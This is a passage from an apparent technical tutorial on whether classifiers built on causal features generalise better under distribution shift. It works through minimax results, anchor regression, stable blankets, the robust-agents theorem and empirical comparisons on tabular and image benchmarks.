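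1. Set the features to some value a. Since someone has fixed them by hand, they carry no information about ε.
2. The average error of any predictor f is then (f_causal(a) − f(a))² + σ². The cross term vanishes because ε averages zero.
3. For f_causal, the first term is zero whatever a is, so its worst-case error is σ².
4. Any other f differs from f_causal at some a. An intervention that sets the features to that value pushes its error above σ².

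A yes/no label does not have this kind of additive noise, but the argument mostly holds. If f gives the probability of "yes", its error at a is the squared gap from the true probability plus the label's variance at a, which now depends on a. The causal predictor still has the smallest worst-case error, but a predictor that is slightly wrong only where the label is almost certain can have the same worst-case error.

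Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a related theorem that does not require the features to be causes. If the distribution of Y given some set of features is the same in every environment, the best predictor from that set is worst-case optimal over all environments with this property. The direct causes are one such set, and there may be others. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that one cannot test whether the property holds in a new environment, however much training data one has, and they doubt that one can prove anything interesting without an assumption of this kind.

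### A chain of three variables

The smallest useful example is the chain X1 → Y → X2:

- X1 := N1
- Y := X1 + N_Y
- X2 := Y + N2

The three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, X1 could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of an illness, and X2 a symptom score.

ERM with squared error learns 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. Each feature differs from Y by one noise term, and the two terms have the same variance, so averaging the features minimizes the expected squared error. The remaining error is 0.5·N_Y − 0.5·N2, with variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The causal predictor uses X1 alone, so its error on the training distribution is N_Y, with variance 1, twice that of ERM.

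Suppose that X2 loses its connection to Y at deployment and becomes independent noise of variance k. ERM's error is then 0.5·X1 + N_Y − 0.5·X2, with variance 0.25 + 1 + 0.25k = 1.25 + 0.25k. This variance grows without limit as k increases, and for every k it exceeds the causal predictor's error variance, which stays at 1.

ERM can also do better in the same model. If X2 still responds to Y but its noise grows to variance v, ERM's error is 0.25 + 0.25v, so using X2 remains better than dropping it until v = 3. Even at that point X2 is useful, because a predictor refitted to the new data would give it a weight of 0.25 and have an error of 0.75. ERM does badly when X2 is noisier because its weight of 0.5 is too high, so lowering the weight would be better than dropping X2 altogether.

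| Change at deployment | ERM, 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | Causal predictor, X1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any change in the distribution of X1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noise in X2 grows to variance v | 0.25 + 0.25v | 1 |
| X2 becomes independent noise of variance k | 1.25 + 0.25k | 1 |
| X2 reverses, X2 := −Y + N2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Y rises by c for reasons outside the model | 0.5 + 0.25c² | 1 + c² |

Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits, uses colour to simulate the reversal in the fifth row. The last row breaks the theorem's assumptions, and the causal predictor performs worse there for every value of c.

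Relying on causes can also lower average error, not only worst-case error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a case in which X2 := g·Y + noise and the coefficient g varies at random from one task to the next. If g averages zero, the causal predictor has a lower average error on new tasks than a regression on the pooled data. If g has a nonzero average, as one would expect of a real symptom, they prove this only for tasks that differ enough from one another.

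### When an assumption fails

The first case is a missing cause. Let Y := X1 + C + N_Y, where C is unrecorded, independent of X1, and has variance 1. As long as the distribution of C stays the same, C only adds noise. The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 2, and the theorem still holds. But if the mean of C shifts by t, that error becomes 2 + t². ERM in this model learns X1/3 + 2·X2/3, and its error is only 0.67 + t²/9, because X2 is an effect of Y and so changes with C, while X1 does not.

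A classifier that uses only causal features can still fail to be a causal predictor if a hidden confounder affects both the features and the label. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the equations X := A + H + N_X and Y := X + 2H + N_Y, where H is hidden and A is +1 or −1 depending on the environment. X is a direct cause of Y, with coefficient 1, but regressing Y on X gives about 1.67 because a high X is also evidence of a high H, which raises Y.

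Which coefficient predicts better depends on which variable shifts. If an intervention replaces A with a fixed shift in X, the causal coefficient, 1, has an error of 5 however large the shift is, while the regression coefficient, 1.67, has a lower error until the shift exceeds 2. If H shifts by t instead, the causal coefficient's error grows by 4t² and the regression coefficient's by only 1.78t². Rothenhäusler and colleagues also find, in a similar model with a shifting confounder, that the true causal effect predicts worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift. They conclude that causal effects protect only against changes in X, not against arbitrary changes.

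A change in Y's mechanism does the most damage. Bühlmann's conditions explicitly exclude it by requiring that an environment neither act on Y directly nor change how Y depends on its causes. Restocking the land in the cow example was such a change. It would ruin a rule based on region as thoroughly as the rule based on grass, even though region is a true cause of which animal is present. Label shift is another case if the disease becomes more common for reasons that the features do not record. A clinic would then do better to keep using the symptoms and correct for the new prevalence.

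The last assumption probably fails most often. The set 𝒬 contains arbitrarily large interventions, but real hospitals differ by limited amounts. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features had the best accuracy in the new environment only after a strong shift, and on 16 real tabular tasks they never beat the full set of features. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The invariant features usually can't be identified from the training environments, and even when they can, they may predict weakly in the environment where the model will be used.

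### Anchor regression

If the likely shifts are limited, a predictor somewhere between ERM and the causal one should do better than either. Anchor regression is a way of choosing it for linear models. The "anchor" A is a variable that nothing else in the model influences and that marks where the data came from, such as a hospital or an experimental batch. The method chooses coefficients b by

b^γ = arg min_b E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xb))²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²]

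P_A(Y − Xb) is the part of the prediction error that is predictable from A. With two hospitals, this is the average error at each hospital. (Id − P_A)(Y − Xb) is the rest of the error. When γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ERM. A larger γ adds a penalty for errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

Return to the chain and suppose that the symptom score reads 1 too high at one training hospital and 1 too low at the other. Put weight b on X2 and 1 − b on X1. The average error at each hospital is then b or −b, and the rest of the error has variance (1 − b)² + b². Anchor regression minimizes

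(1 − b)² + b² + γb²

which gives b = 1/(2 + γ). ERM uses a weight of 1/3, γ = 5 gives 1/7, and as γ grows the weight goes to zero, which is the causal predictor.

At a new hospital where the score is off by c, the average squared error is (1 − b)² + b² + c²b². This is the training objective with c² in place of γ, so the objective equals the worst-case error over all hospitals with c² ≤ γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this equality for linear models in general, including those with hidden confounders and those where A acts directly on Y. The equality requires the new shifts to be in directions in which A already moved the training data.

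| Predictor | Weight on X2 | Error, c = 0 | Error, c = 2 | Error, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1/3 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1/7 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing γ still requires a guess about how far future environments will differ from the training ones. Bühlmann suggests either deciding in advance how much protection one wants or holding out some training environments and choosing the γ that minimizes the worst error on them. The 2025 paper *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* describes a similar path from the most predictive solution to the causal one. In one of its examples, an intermediate solution beats both ends because the effects of Y weaken slightly at deployment but do not vanish.

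Varied training data can reduce a classifier's reliance on non-causal features without any special method. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, analyse the same chain with a shift added to X2. If the shifts have variance s across the training environments, ordinary least squares gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + s), which is 0.1 when s = 8. ERM is therefore most vulnerable when the training hospitals resemble one another and the new hospital differs from them.

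### The stable blanket

Anchor regression limits the size of the shifts. Another compromise is to limit which variables can shift, and to keep as predictors all effects of Y that the shifts don't affect. Suppose the chain has a second symptom, X3 := Y + N3, whose mechanism is the same in every hospital. The average of X1 and X3 then has an error of 0.5 however X2 shifts, which is half the error of the causal predictor.

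Pfister and colleagues call the set of features to use here the *stable blanket*. The procedure for finding it first discards every effect of Y whose own equation changes between environments, along with everything downstream of those effects. It then takes the smallest set of remaining features that makes the others uninformative about Y. This set consists of the direct causes of Y, the remaining direct effects of Y, and the other direct causes of those effects. If no equation changes, it is the set a good predictor would use anyway. If every equation except Y's changes, only the direct causes remain. Pfister and colleagues prove that, when all the variables are observed and no intervention acts on Y directly, a regression on the stable blanket has the lowest error among regressions that stay valid in new environments.

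Kostin and colleagues illustrate the choice with skin cancer. One symptom shifts because the two patient populations have different skin tones, and a second may or may not shift. Discarding both symptoms is safe, but it wastes information if the second is stable. A few labelled cases from the new population can show which candidate model is better, but only if the models differ enough. If two models' errors differ by Δ, reliably picking the better one takes on the order of 1/Δ labelled cases, and no algorithm can do it with fewer. Large shifts tend to produce large differences in error, so knowing the causal graph is most useful when the populations differ a lot.

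For images, the stable blanket is arguably a better guide than the minimax theorem. When people are told which digit to write, the picture contains no direct causes of the label, so using only direct causes would mean ignoring the picture and guessing the most common digit. A classifier should rely on the strokes because the process that produces them from digits is stable, which is a claim about which effects shift.

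*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) shows that when some variables are hidden, interventions must not act on Y or on any variable that hidden common causes connect to Y, directly or through a series of such links. Without some condition of this kind, there may be no stable set of features.

Using all the stable information is not always best, either. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) study predictors that also use features downstream of a shifting variable, treating that variable as if someone had set it by hand. They prove that adding such stable information can raise the worst-case error. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that a scanner has two modes. In mode 0, the scan is positive for every sick patient and for 10% of healthy ones. In mode 1, it is positive at random. Each mode works the same way in every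 hospital, so a predictor gives a disease probability of 0.53 for a positive scan in mode 0, 0 for a negative scan in mode 0, and 0.1 for any scan in mode 1.

A hospital's staff might use the same scanner but choose the mode differently, with mode 1 for all sick patients and mode 0 for all healthy ones. The predictor would then give every sick patient a probability of 0.1 and one healthy patient in ten a probability of 0.53. Its average squared error would be 0.106, which is worse than the 0.09 from ignoring the scan and answering 0.1 for everyone.

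### Whether robustness requires a causal model

Relying on causes can make a classifier robust, and Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result in the other direction in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent that performs well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of the process behind the data. Their agent observes some features and makes a decision, and its score depends on the decision and the state of the world. A classifier is such an agent, and its decision is its guess at the label.

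The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent does well after any change that sets a variable or transforms its value without regard to the other variables, and after any random mixture of such changes. This includes changes to hidden variables.
- The agent receives a description of the change as an input.
- Its decision does not alter the parts of the world that determine its score.
- The best decision is not the same in every environment.

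"Doing well" means having low *regret*, the shortfall from the best score possible in that environment. If the regret is zero, then for almost all such tasks the agent's decisions determine the graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the score. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose the agent bets on whether Y is 0 or 1, and an experimenter wants to know p, the chance that Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1. The experimenter tells the agent that someone will set X to 1 with probability q and will otherwise force Y to be 0. The chance that Y = 1 is then qp, so a perfect bettor switches from 0 to 1 when qp passes one half. If the switch comes at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. (If p is below one half, the experimenter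 forces Y to be 1 instead.) Repeating this with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y.

An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections to the way Richens and Everitt present their result. The first is that real agents have to discover through their senses that the world has changed, while the agent in the theorem is told. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. The second objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent, but this does not show that the agent contains such a model as a separate part or consults it. This objection seems right, but it applies mainly to the term "world model", since Richens and Everitt's formal claim is that the agent's policy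 is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

The third condition matters less for classifiers. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

The theorem implies less about a plain classifier than its title suggests, because low regret is a much stricter standard than low worst-case error. In the chain, the predictor X1 is worst-case optimal, but when nothing has shifted, its error is 1 and the best possible is 0.5, so its regret is 0.5. The predictor also contains no information about how X2 arises. A classifier can therefore be robust in the minimax sense while capturing only one equation of the causal model.

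A plain classifier also gives the same answer to the same image wherever it is used. In the screening example, the right probability of disease for a person with the sign was much lower in the screening programme than at the hospital, and no fixed function of the sign can output both. A plain classifier therefore cannot achieve near-zero regret under all the shifts in the theorem, however well it is trained. Good accuracy on a few shifted test sets is a much weaker result, and the theorem does not imply that a network with such accuracy has learned the causal graph. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to imply some causal knowledge, but they leave that for future work.

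The theorem applies more strongly to systems that adapt to each new site. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to both covariate shift and label shift implicitly requires causal discovery, because the system must work out whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Labelled data from a single environment is generally not enough to determine this. In the screening programme, the estimate of how many people were sick depended on the causal direction, so a system that reliably got the estimate right would need some other source of information about that direction.

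## Tests of whether causal features generalise better

The minimax theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not establish how causal features perform under the shifts found in real data. Nastl and Hardt tested this on tabular data, where columns have names like "education" and "marital status", so they could consult medical and social research on whether each column causes the label.

### Sixteen tabular tasks

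The tasks are classification problems, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or dies in hospital. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. Each dataset has several domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task, and the models were trained on some domains and tested on a different one.

Nastl and Hardt called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. The *arguably causal* features include these, as well as features whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain and features that the label may also affect. A feature is *anticausal* if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

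For diabetes, the four causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status (research links marital stress to the disease). Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin therapy can also make people gain weight. Diet and exercise are also only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change both. The anticausal features include high blood pressure, heart disease, strokes and current health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages people to get insured.

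| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

The theorem requires all the real causes to be included, but the strict causal sets are very small. Five features out of 7,491 can hardly include everything that affects whether a hospital patient dies, and Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their rule may exclude real causes.

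For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also trained methods that compare domains, including causal ones such as IRM. They tuned each method for 50 rounds and selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, as someone without labels from the new domain would have to do. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

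### All features against causal features

In all 16 tasks, the full set of features gave the best accuracy, within the error bars, in both the training domains and the new one, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. In the new domain, the plotted results span about twenty percentage points for income but only about one for diabetes, even including a predictor that always gives the most common answer.

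The full feature set was usually at least as stable as the causal features, although one might expect a causal predictor to give up some accuracy in return for stability. In seven tasks, the full set's accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority outcome for every case. The drop in accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a method, since a constant prediction can be very stable but useless. The causal models essentially predicted the majority outcome in seven of the 16 tasks.

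In all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This was surprising, because on their own the anticausal features did no better in the training domains than always predicting the most common class, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Part of the explanation may be that a feature affects accuracy only when it changes the prediction, so a feature that doesn't help alone can help in combination with others. Suppose 13% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure raises the probability to 30%. A classifier using only blood pressure still predicts "no" for everyone. But suppose a person's other features already put the probability at 35%. If blood pressure is independent of those features both among people with diabetes and among people without it, high blood pressure raises the probability to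 about 61%, and the prediction changes to "yes". This effect does not explain why the gain persisted after the shift, which requires the relation between diabetes and blood pressure to be reasonably similar in the new domain.

Since the sorting involved judgement, Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in it could explain the results. They removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. The only exceptions to the main finding came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every subset that beat the full set of features there lacked the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the label, so dropping a cause helped. Perhaps the same skill was harder for students in the new domain, which would mean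 that the mechanism producing the label had changed, but Nastl and Hardt leave the question open.

Algorithms that look for causes automatically did not do better. One of them, the PC algorithm, listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result. PC found causes in only four of 14 tasks.

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings contradict the idea that typical tabular data meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. They put the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect a causal relation to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

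They also suggest why ordinary training may be enough. If two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the recorded features define those kinds, the most accurate classifier is the same in both. A flexible model with plenty of data can get close to that classifier using every column, in which case selecting causal features would not improve accuracy. But if sick people become more common among people with identical records, the best prediction can change, as it did in the screening programme.

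### Hidden confounders and their proxies

*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, ICLR 2026) gives a different explanation, which is that hidden confounders affect both the features and the label, and their distribution changes between environments. Features that are neither causes nor effects of the label may then help because they carry information about the confounders.

A small example shows how this works. Hospital A receives only severe cases and treats 90% of them with a drug. Hospital B receives only mild cases and treats 10%. The drug lowers the chance of still being ill after a month by ten percentage points in both:

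| | Ill if treated | Ill if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, severe cases | 89% | 99% |
| Hospital B, mild cases | 1% | 11% |
| Both together | 80% | 20% |

In the pooled data, the drug seems to make people four times as likely to stay ill. This reversal is known as *Simpson's paradox*. It happens because severity, which the dataset does not record, affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

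A model trained on the pooled data learns "ill if treated" and is right 80% of the time. At a third hospital, which receives severe cases but treats only 10% of them, it is right 10% of the time. Knowing that the drug works does not fix this. Averaged over severe and mild cases, the drug lowers the risk from 55% to 45%, which gives the rule "ill if untreated". That rule is right 90% of the time at the third hospital but only 20% at the first two. The drug has the same effect everywhere, but predicting well requires some idea of how severe the cases are.

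Now suppose the records also show who arrived by ambulance, and that 95% of severe cases and 5% of mild ones did. The ambulance has no effect on recovery, but the rule "ill if they came by ambulance" is right 86% of the time at the first two hospitals and 93% at the third. Arrival by ambulance is a *proxy* for severity. Reddy and colleagues call such features "informative covariates" and argue that adding them makes the relation between features and label vary less across environments. But using a proxy is also risky, because if the third hospital sent an ambulance for everyone, arrival by ambulance would no longer indicate severity.

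Reddy and colleagues state their argument in terms of *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let φ be the features that a model extracts, Ŷ its prediction, Y the label and E the environment. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½[I(φ; E) + I(Y; E) − I(φ; E | Y) − I(Y; E | φ)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The table gives each term for the first two hospitals when the only feature is the treatment and the model predicts "ill if treated".

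| Term | What it measures | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional informativeness, I(φ; Y \| E) | How well the features predict the label within a hospital | 0.01 |
| Feature shift, I(φ; E) | How much the features differ between hospitals | 0.53 |
| Label shift, I(Y; E) | How much the label differs between hospitals | 0.53 |
| Variation, I(φ; E \| Y) | How much the features differ between hospitals among patients with the same label | 0.26 |
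| Concept shift, I(Y; E \| φ) | How much the label differs between hospitals among patients with the same features | 0.26 |
| Residual, I(φ; Y \| Ŷ) | What the features reveal about the label beyond the prediction | 0 |

The total is 0.01 + ½(0.53 + 0.53 − 0.26 − 0.26) = 0.28 bits. Almost all of it comes from differences between the hospitals, which is why the rule fails at a third one.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any data. Reddy and colleagues make the stronger claim that if a hidden confounder shifts, and the features either cause the label or are effects of it, the four terms in square brackets cancel, leaving only conditional informativeness minus the residual. They conclude that models should learn relations specific to each value of the confounder rather than one invariant relation.

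This theorem cannot be right as stated. In the hospital example, the treatment affects the outcome and severity affects both, as the theorem requires, but the four terms do not cancel and contribute 0.27 of the 0.28 bits. The proof requires variation to be at least as large as feature shift when the features cause the label, but here variation is only half as large. The case for proxies does not depend on the cancellation, which may be roughly true in some datasets but has to be measured.

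### Which explanation fits the results

Reddy and colleagues also report average accuracy in new domains for the feature sets that Nastl and Hardt defined. Group DRO trains the model to reduce its error on the group where it does worst, and V-REx penalises differences in error between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
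| Neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| V-REx | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

Most of the improvement comes from moving from the causal set to the arguably causal set. For boosted trees, this adds 6.8 percentage points, and the remaining features add only 0.3. Three of the five methods do slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal set. The strict causal sets therefore seem to do worse mainly because they leave out arguably causal features, and much less because they leave out features that are clearly not causes. This agrees with Nastl and Hardt's own results, in which the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable between the full set and the arguably causal set in 15 of 16 tasks.

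Some features in the arguably causal set are probably real causes that lacked firm evidence, while others, like obesity, may predict diabetes partly because they are effects of it. The table does not show how much each kind contributes, but the gains from anticausal features suggest that both do.

Missing causes and hidden confounders are also hard to tell apart in these data. If the table omits a real cause of the label, a change in that cause's distribution changes the relation between the remaining features and the label, whether or not the cause also affects those features. In an earlier example, the average of a missing cause shifted, and a feature caused by the label helped prediction because it responded to the missing cause. Confounding, where the missing cause also affects the features, is plausible for income or health, but the accuracy figures do not distinguish it from other cases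 of a missing cause.

Mild shifts probably explain much of the rest. If blood pressure relates to diabetes in roughly the same way in every group, discarding it loses useful evidence without making the model more robust. But mild shifts alone don't explain why causal models often lost more accuracy in the new domain. Incomplete causal sets could explain that, and so could the models that always predict the majority outcome, since their accuracy falls by exactly as much as that outcome's share of cases.

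### Choosing a model with a few labelled cases

A hospital that doesn't know how large the shift will be could label a few of its own cases before choosing a model. Kostin and colleagues work out when causal knowledge helps with this in linear regression. They represent that knowledge as a collection I of candidate feature sets, each with a model trained on plentiful data from the old setting. The hospital could instead ignore the candidates and train a new model on its n_Q labelled cases, but with d features, that model's error would exceed the best possible by roughly d/n_Q.

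Their procedure first discards any candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of the newly trained model. If none survive, it returns the new model. Otherwise it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discards those far from the average, and repeats. With enough old data and a limited shift in the features, it matches the best candidate as long as every other candidate's error in the new setting is higher by more than about

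log|I| / n_Q

where |I| is the number of candidates. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases generally needs a gap of about the square root of this. With 512 candidates and 60 labelled cases, the two figures are 0.10 and 0.32, leaving out constants.

Choosing between two candidates whose errors differ by Δ requires the 1/Δ labelled cases mentioned earlier. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether longer lists of candidates need the factor log|I|. When Δ is tiny, choosing the wrong candidate adds very little error, so knowing the right one in advance would not have helped much.

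One of their examples shows how error depends on the size of the shift. The label Y has two causes, X1 and X2, and two effects, X3 and X4. All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new setting, X1, X2 and X3 shift by t, while X4 keeps its mechanism. A model that uses only the causes has an error of 1 whatever t is. Adding X4 reduces the error to 0.5. A model that uses all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9.

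| Shift t | Error with all features | Gap to the stable set (0.5) | Labelled cases needed, roughly 1/gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.007 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1 |

The last column also omits constants, and the theorem needs a minimum number of cases that grows with the number of features. The model with all features is best for small shifts, and a few cases are enough to recognise it, while the stable set is clearly better for large shifts. The choice is hardest, and matters least, for shifts in between, around t = 1.2.

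The example fits Nastl and Hardt's results well. The causes alone beat the full set only when t exceeds √6, or about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise in X3. A shift that large is possible after a hospital replaces a measuring device, but unlikely between neighbouring states or successive years of a survey.

In simulations of this example with only four labelled cases, the procedure did worse than the stable set at medium shifts, and longer candidate lists made the problem worse. With eight labelled cases, the problem was considerably smaller.

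Kostin and colleagues also tried the procedure on real data. Their most informative experiment uses a *light tunnel*, a laboratory device with lamps, polarising filters and light sensors, whose causal graph is known because people built it. They trained on three settings and tested on a fourth, in which an intervention caused a strong shift. The model trained on pooled data from the first three settings had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction, a standard causal method. The new procedure had a low error with only a few labelled cases. This is one of the real datasets that Nastl and Hardt asked for, though the device was designed for testing causal methods.

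In another experiment, Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others in human cells. The tests for invariance rejected every set of features, probably because many unobserved genes act as confounders, so they used all 512 possible sets as candidates. This amounts to having no causal knowledge, so the experiment tests the selection procedure and provides little evidence about the value of causes.

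In the last experiment, the task was to predict the brightness of the lamps from images taken by a camera inside the tunnel, using features computed by CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. ERM, IRM and group DRO produced very similar models with large errors, which Kostin and colleagues attribute to flexible features and too little variety in the three training settings. Their procedure chose well among 21 candidates. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases did worse than training a new model on those cases.

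### Adjusting unstable features

When labels from the new setting are not available, another option is to keep the unstable features and adjust how the model uses them. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) guides this adjustment with predictions made from the stable features.

The arithmetic resembles the earlier estimate of disease prevalence. Suppose a classifier for tinted digits can use shape, which is right 75% of the time everywhere, and colour, which was right 90% of the time in training. In the new setting nobody knows how often colour is right, so call this share c. If the two make their errors independently for each label, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

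agreement = 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c

Measuring how often shape and colour agree requires no labels. If they agree on 30% of the new images, then c = 0.10, so each colour now usually indicates the opposite class. The classifier can reverse its use of colour and be right 90% of the time, while a classifier that had discarded colour would remain at 75%.

This works only if at least one feature is stable and has a known accuracy other than 50%. If shape were right only half the time, the agreement would be 50% for every value of c. The errors in shape and colour must also be independent, which fails if, say, poor lighting makes both hard to read. Under those conditions, a stable feature is useful even when it is a weak predictor, because its agreement with the stronger features shows how they relate to the label. Nastl and Hardt did not test causal features for this purpose.

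### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

A causal method can show an advantage only if some relation that the ordinary model relies on changes enough in the test domain. In Kostin and colleagues' example, a benchmark with shifts below 1.2 would always rank the full model first, and would not show how the models perform at a shift of 3.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates how much results depend on the choice of domains. Its experiment uses three domains of Colored MNIST: colour matches the label in 90% of images in the first and 80% in the second, and the relation is reversed in the third. The baseline methods do well on the first two domains and badly on the third. Adding a fourth domain in which colour matches the label 70% of the time leaves this large gap in place, but adding one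 with an 80% reversed relation instead brings the worst result much closer to the typical one.

The same methods can therefore look fragile or fairly robust on the same digits, depending on which domains the benchmark includes. Using colour improves scores when no domain is reversed. If reversed domains appear in training as well as testing, ordinary training can learn that colour is unreliable. A causal method has a clear advantage only when the training domains vary enough to identify the unstable feature but not enough for ordinary training to stop using it.

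The finding that using all features won on 16 tasks therefore applies to the kinds of shift in those tasks. It is still important, because most of the tasks come from a benchmark of natural shifts and nobody constructed them to make causal methods fail. Someone who expects a similar shift, such as from applying a survey model to another state, has good reason to use all the features, but the tasks provide little evidence about what happens when the recording system changes. Nastl and Hardt themselves mention hospital mortality across a change of clinical information system as a case where causal methods may be useful.

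Two recent papers use causal ideas more loosely and report gains on tabular data. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features. On census data, its models kept 91.4–95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of the three shifts, a rival method based on correlations did worse than using the raw features. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for sets of features that give prediction errors that are low on average and similar across environments. It reports better accuracy than competing methods on real tabular data with distribution shifts.

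Neither result contradicts Nastl and Hardt. Both methods also reward predictive power, and neither restricts the model to known causes, so they are closer to the stable blanket than to the strict causal sets. The percentage of performance retained is a weak measure by itself, as the hospital mortality task showed.

### From tables to images

Results on images partly resemble those on tabular data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched the best specialised methods across seven image datasets. But it compared training methods rather than sets of features. An image has no column that can be removed to exclude the background, so a method may fail because it never isolated the stable features, even if those features would have worked.

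The balance between stable and unstable features is probably different too. The causal columns for income or diabetes are weak predictors, so relying on them alone is expensive. An animal's shape is usually enough to identify it, and a classifier that could extract the shape perfectly would lose little by ignoring the grass. The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues gives some support for this, since cropping pictures to the animal reduced the error at both old and new sites. (Cropping makes the animal larger in the picture as well, so background is not the only difference.)

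Nastl and Hardt's strict rule would also be strange to apply to images, since it would exclude the strokes of a digit that someone was asked to write. Their finding that anticausal features help in new domains agrees with the usual practice in image recognition. The tabular results are a reason not to discard a useful feature merely because it is not a cause.

There is some positive evidence for images. Nastl and Hardt point to promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) on camera-trap animals and on a dataset of urban and non-urban scenes. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) reports consistent gains on several benchmarks from favouring features whose removal changes the model's predictions in every domain. However, this criterion measures which features the model uses, and those features can lack a stable relation to the label. For example,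 removing the grass from an image would also change the prediction of a classifier that recognises cows by grass.

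## Learning stable features from several environments

Nastl and Hardt could sort columns into causes and effects because each column had a name and a body of research behind it. Nobody can do that for pixels, or for the unnamed features inside a neural network. Another approach is to collect data from several environments, record which environment each example came from, and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The differences between environments partly make up for not knowing the causal graph.

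The standard practice of shuffling data discards information about how the data differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST shuffled the handwriting so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This also destroyed the evidence about which properties of a digit vary from writer to writer.

### Testing every subset of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the stability of causal relations in reverse. If the label's relation to some set of features differs between environments, that set cannot be the full set of direct causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, has three steps:

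1. For every subset of the features, test whether a regression of the label on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
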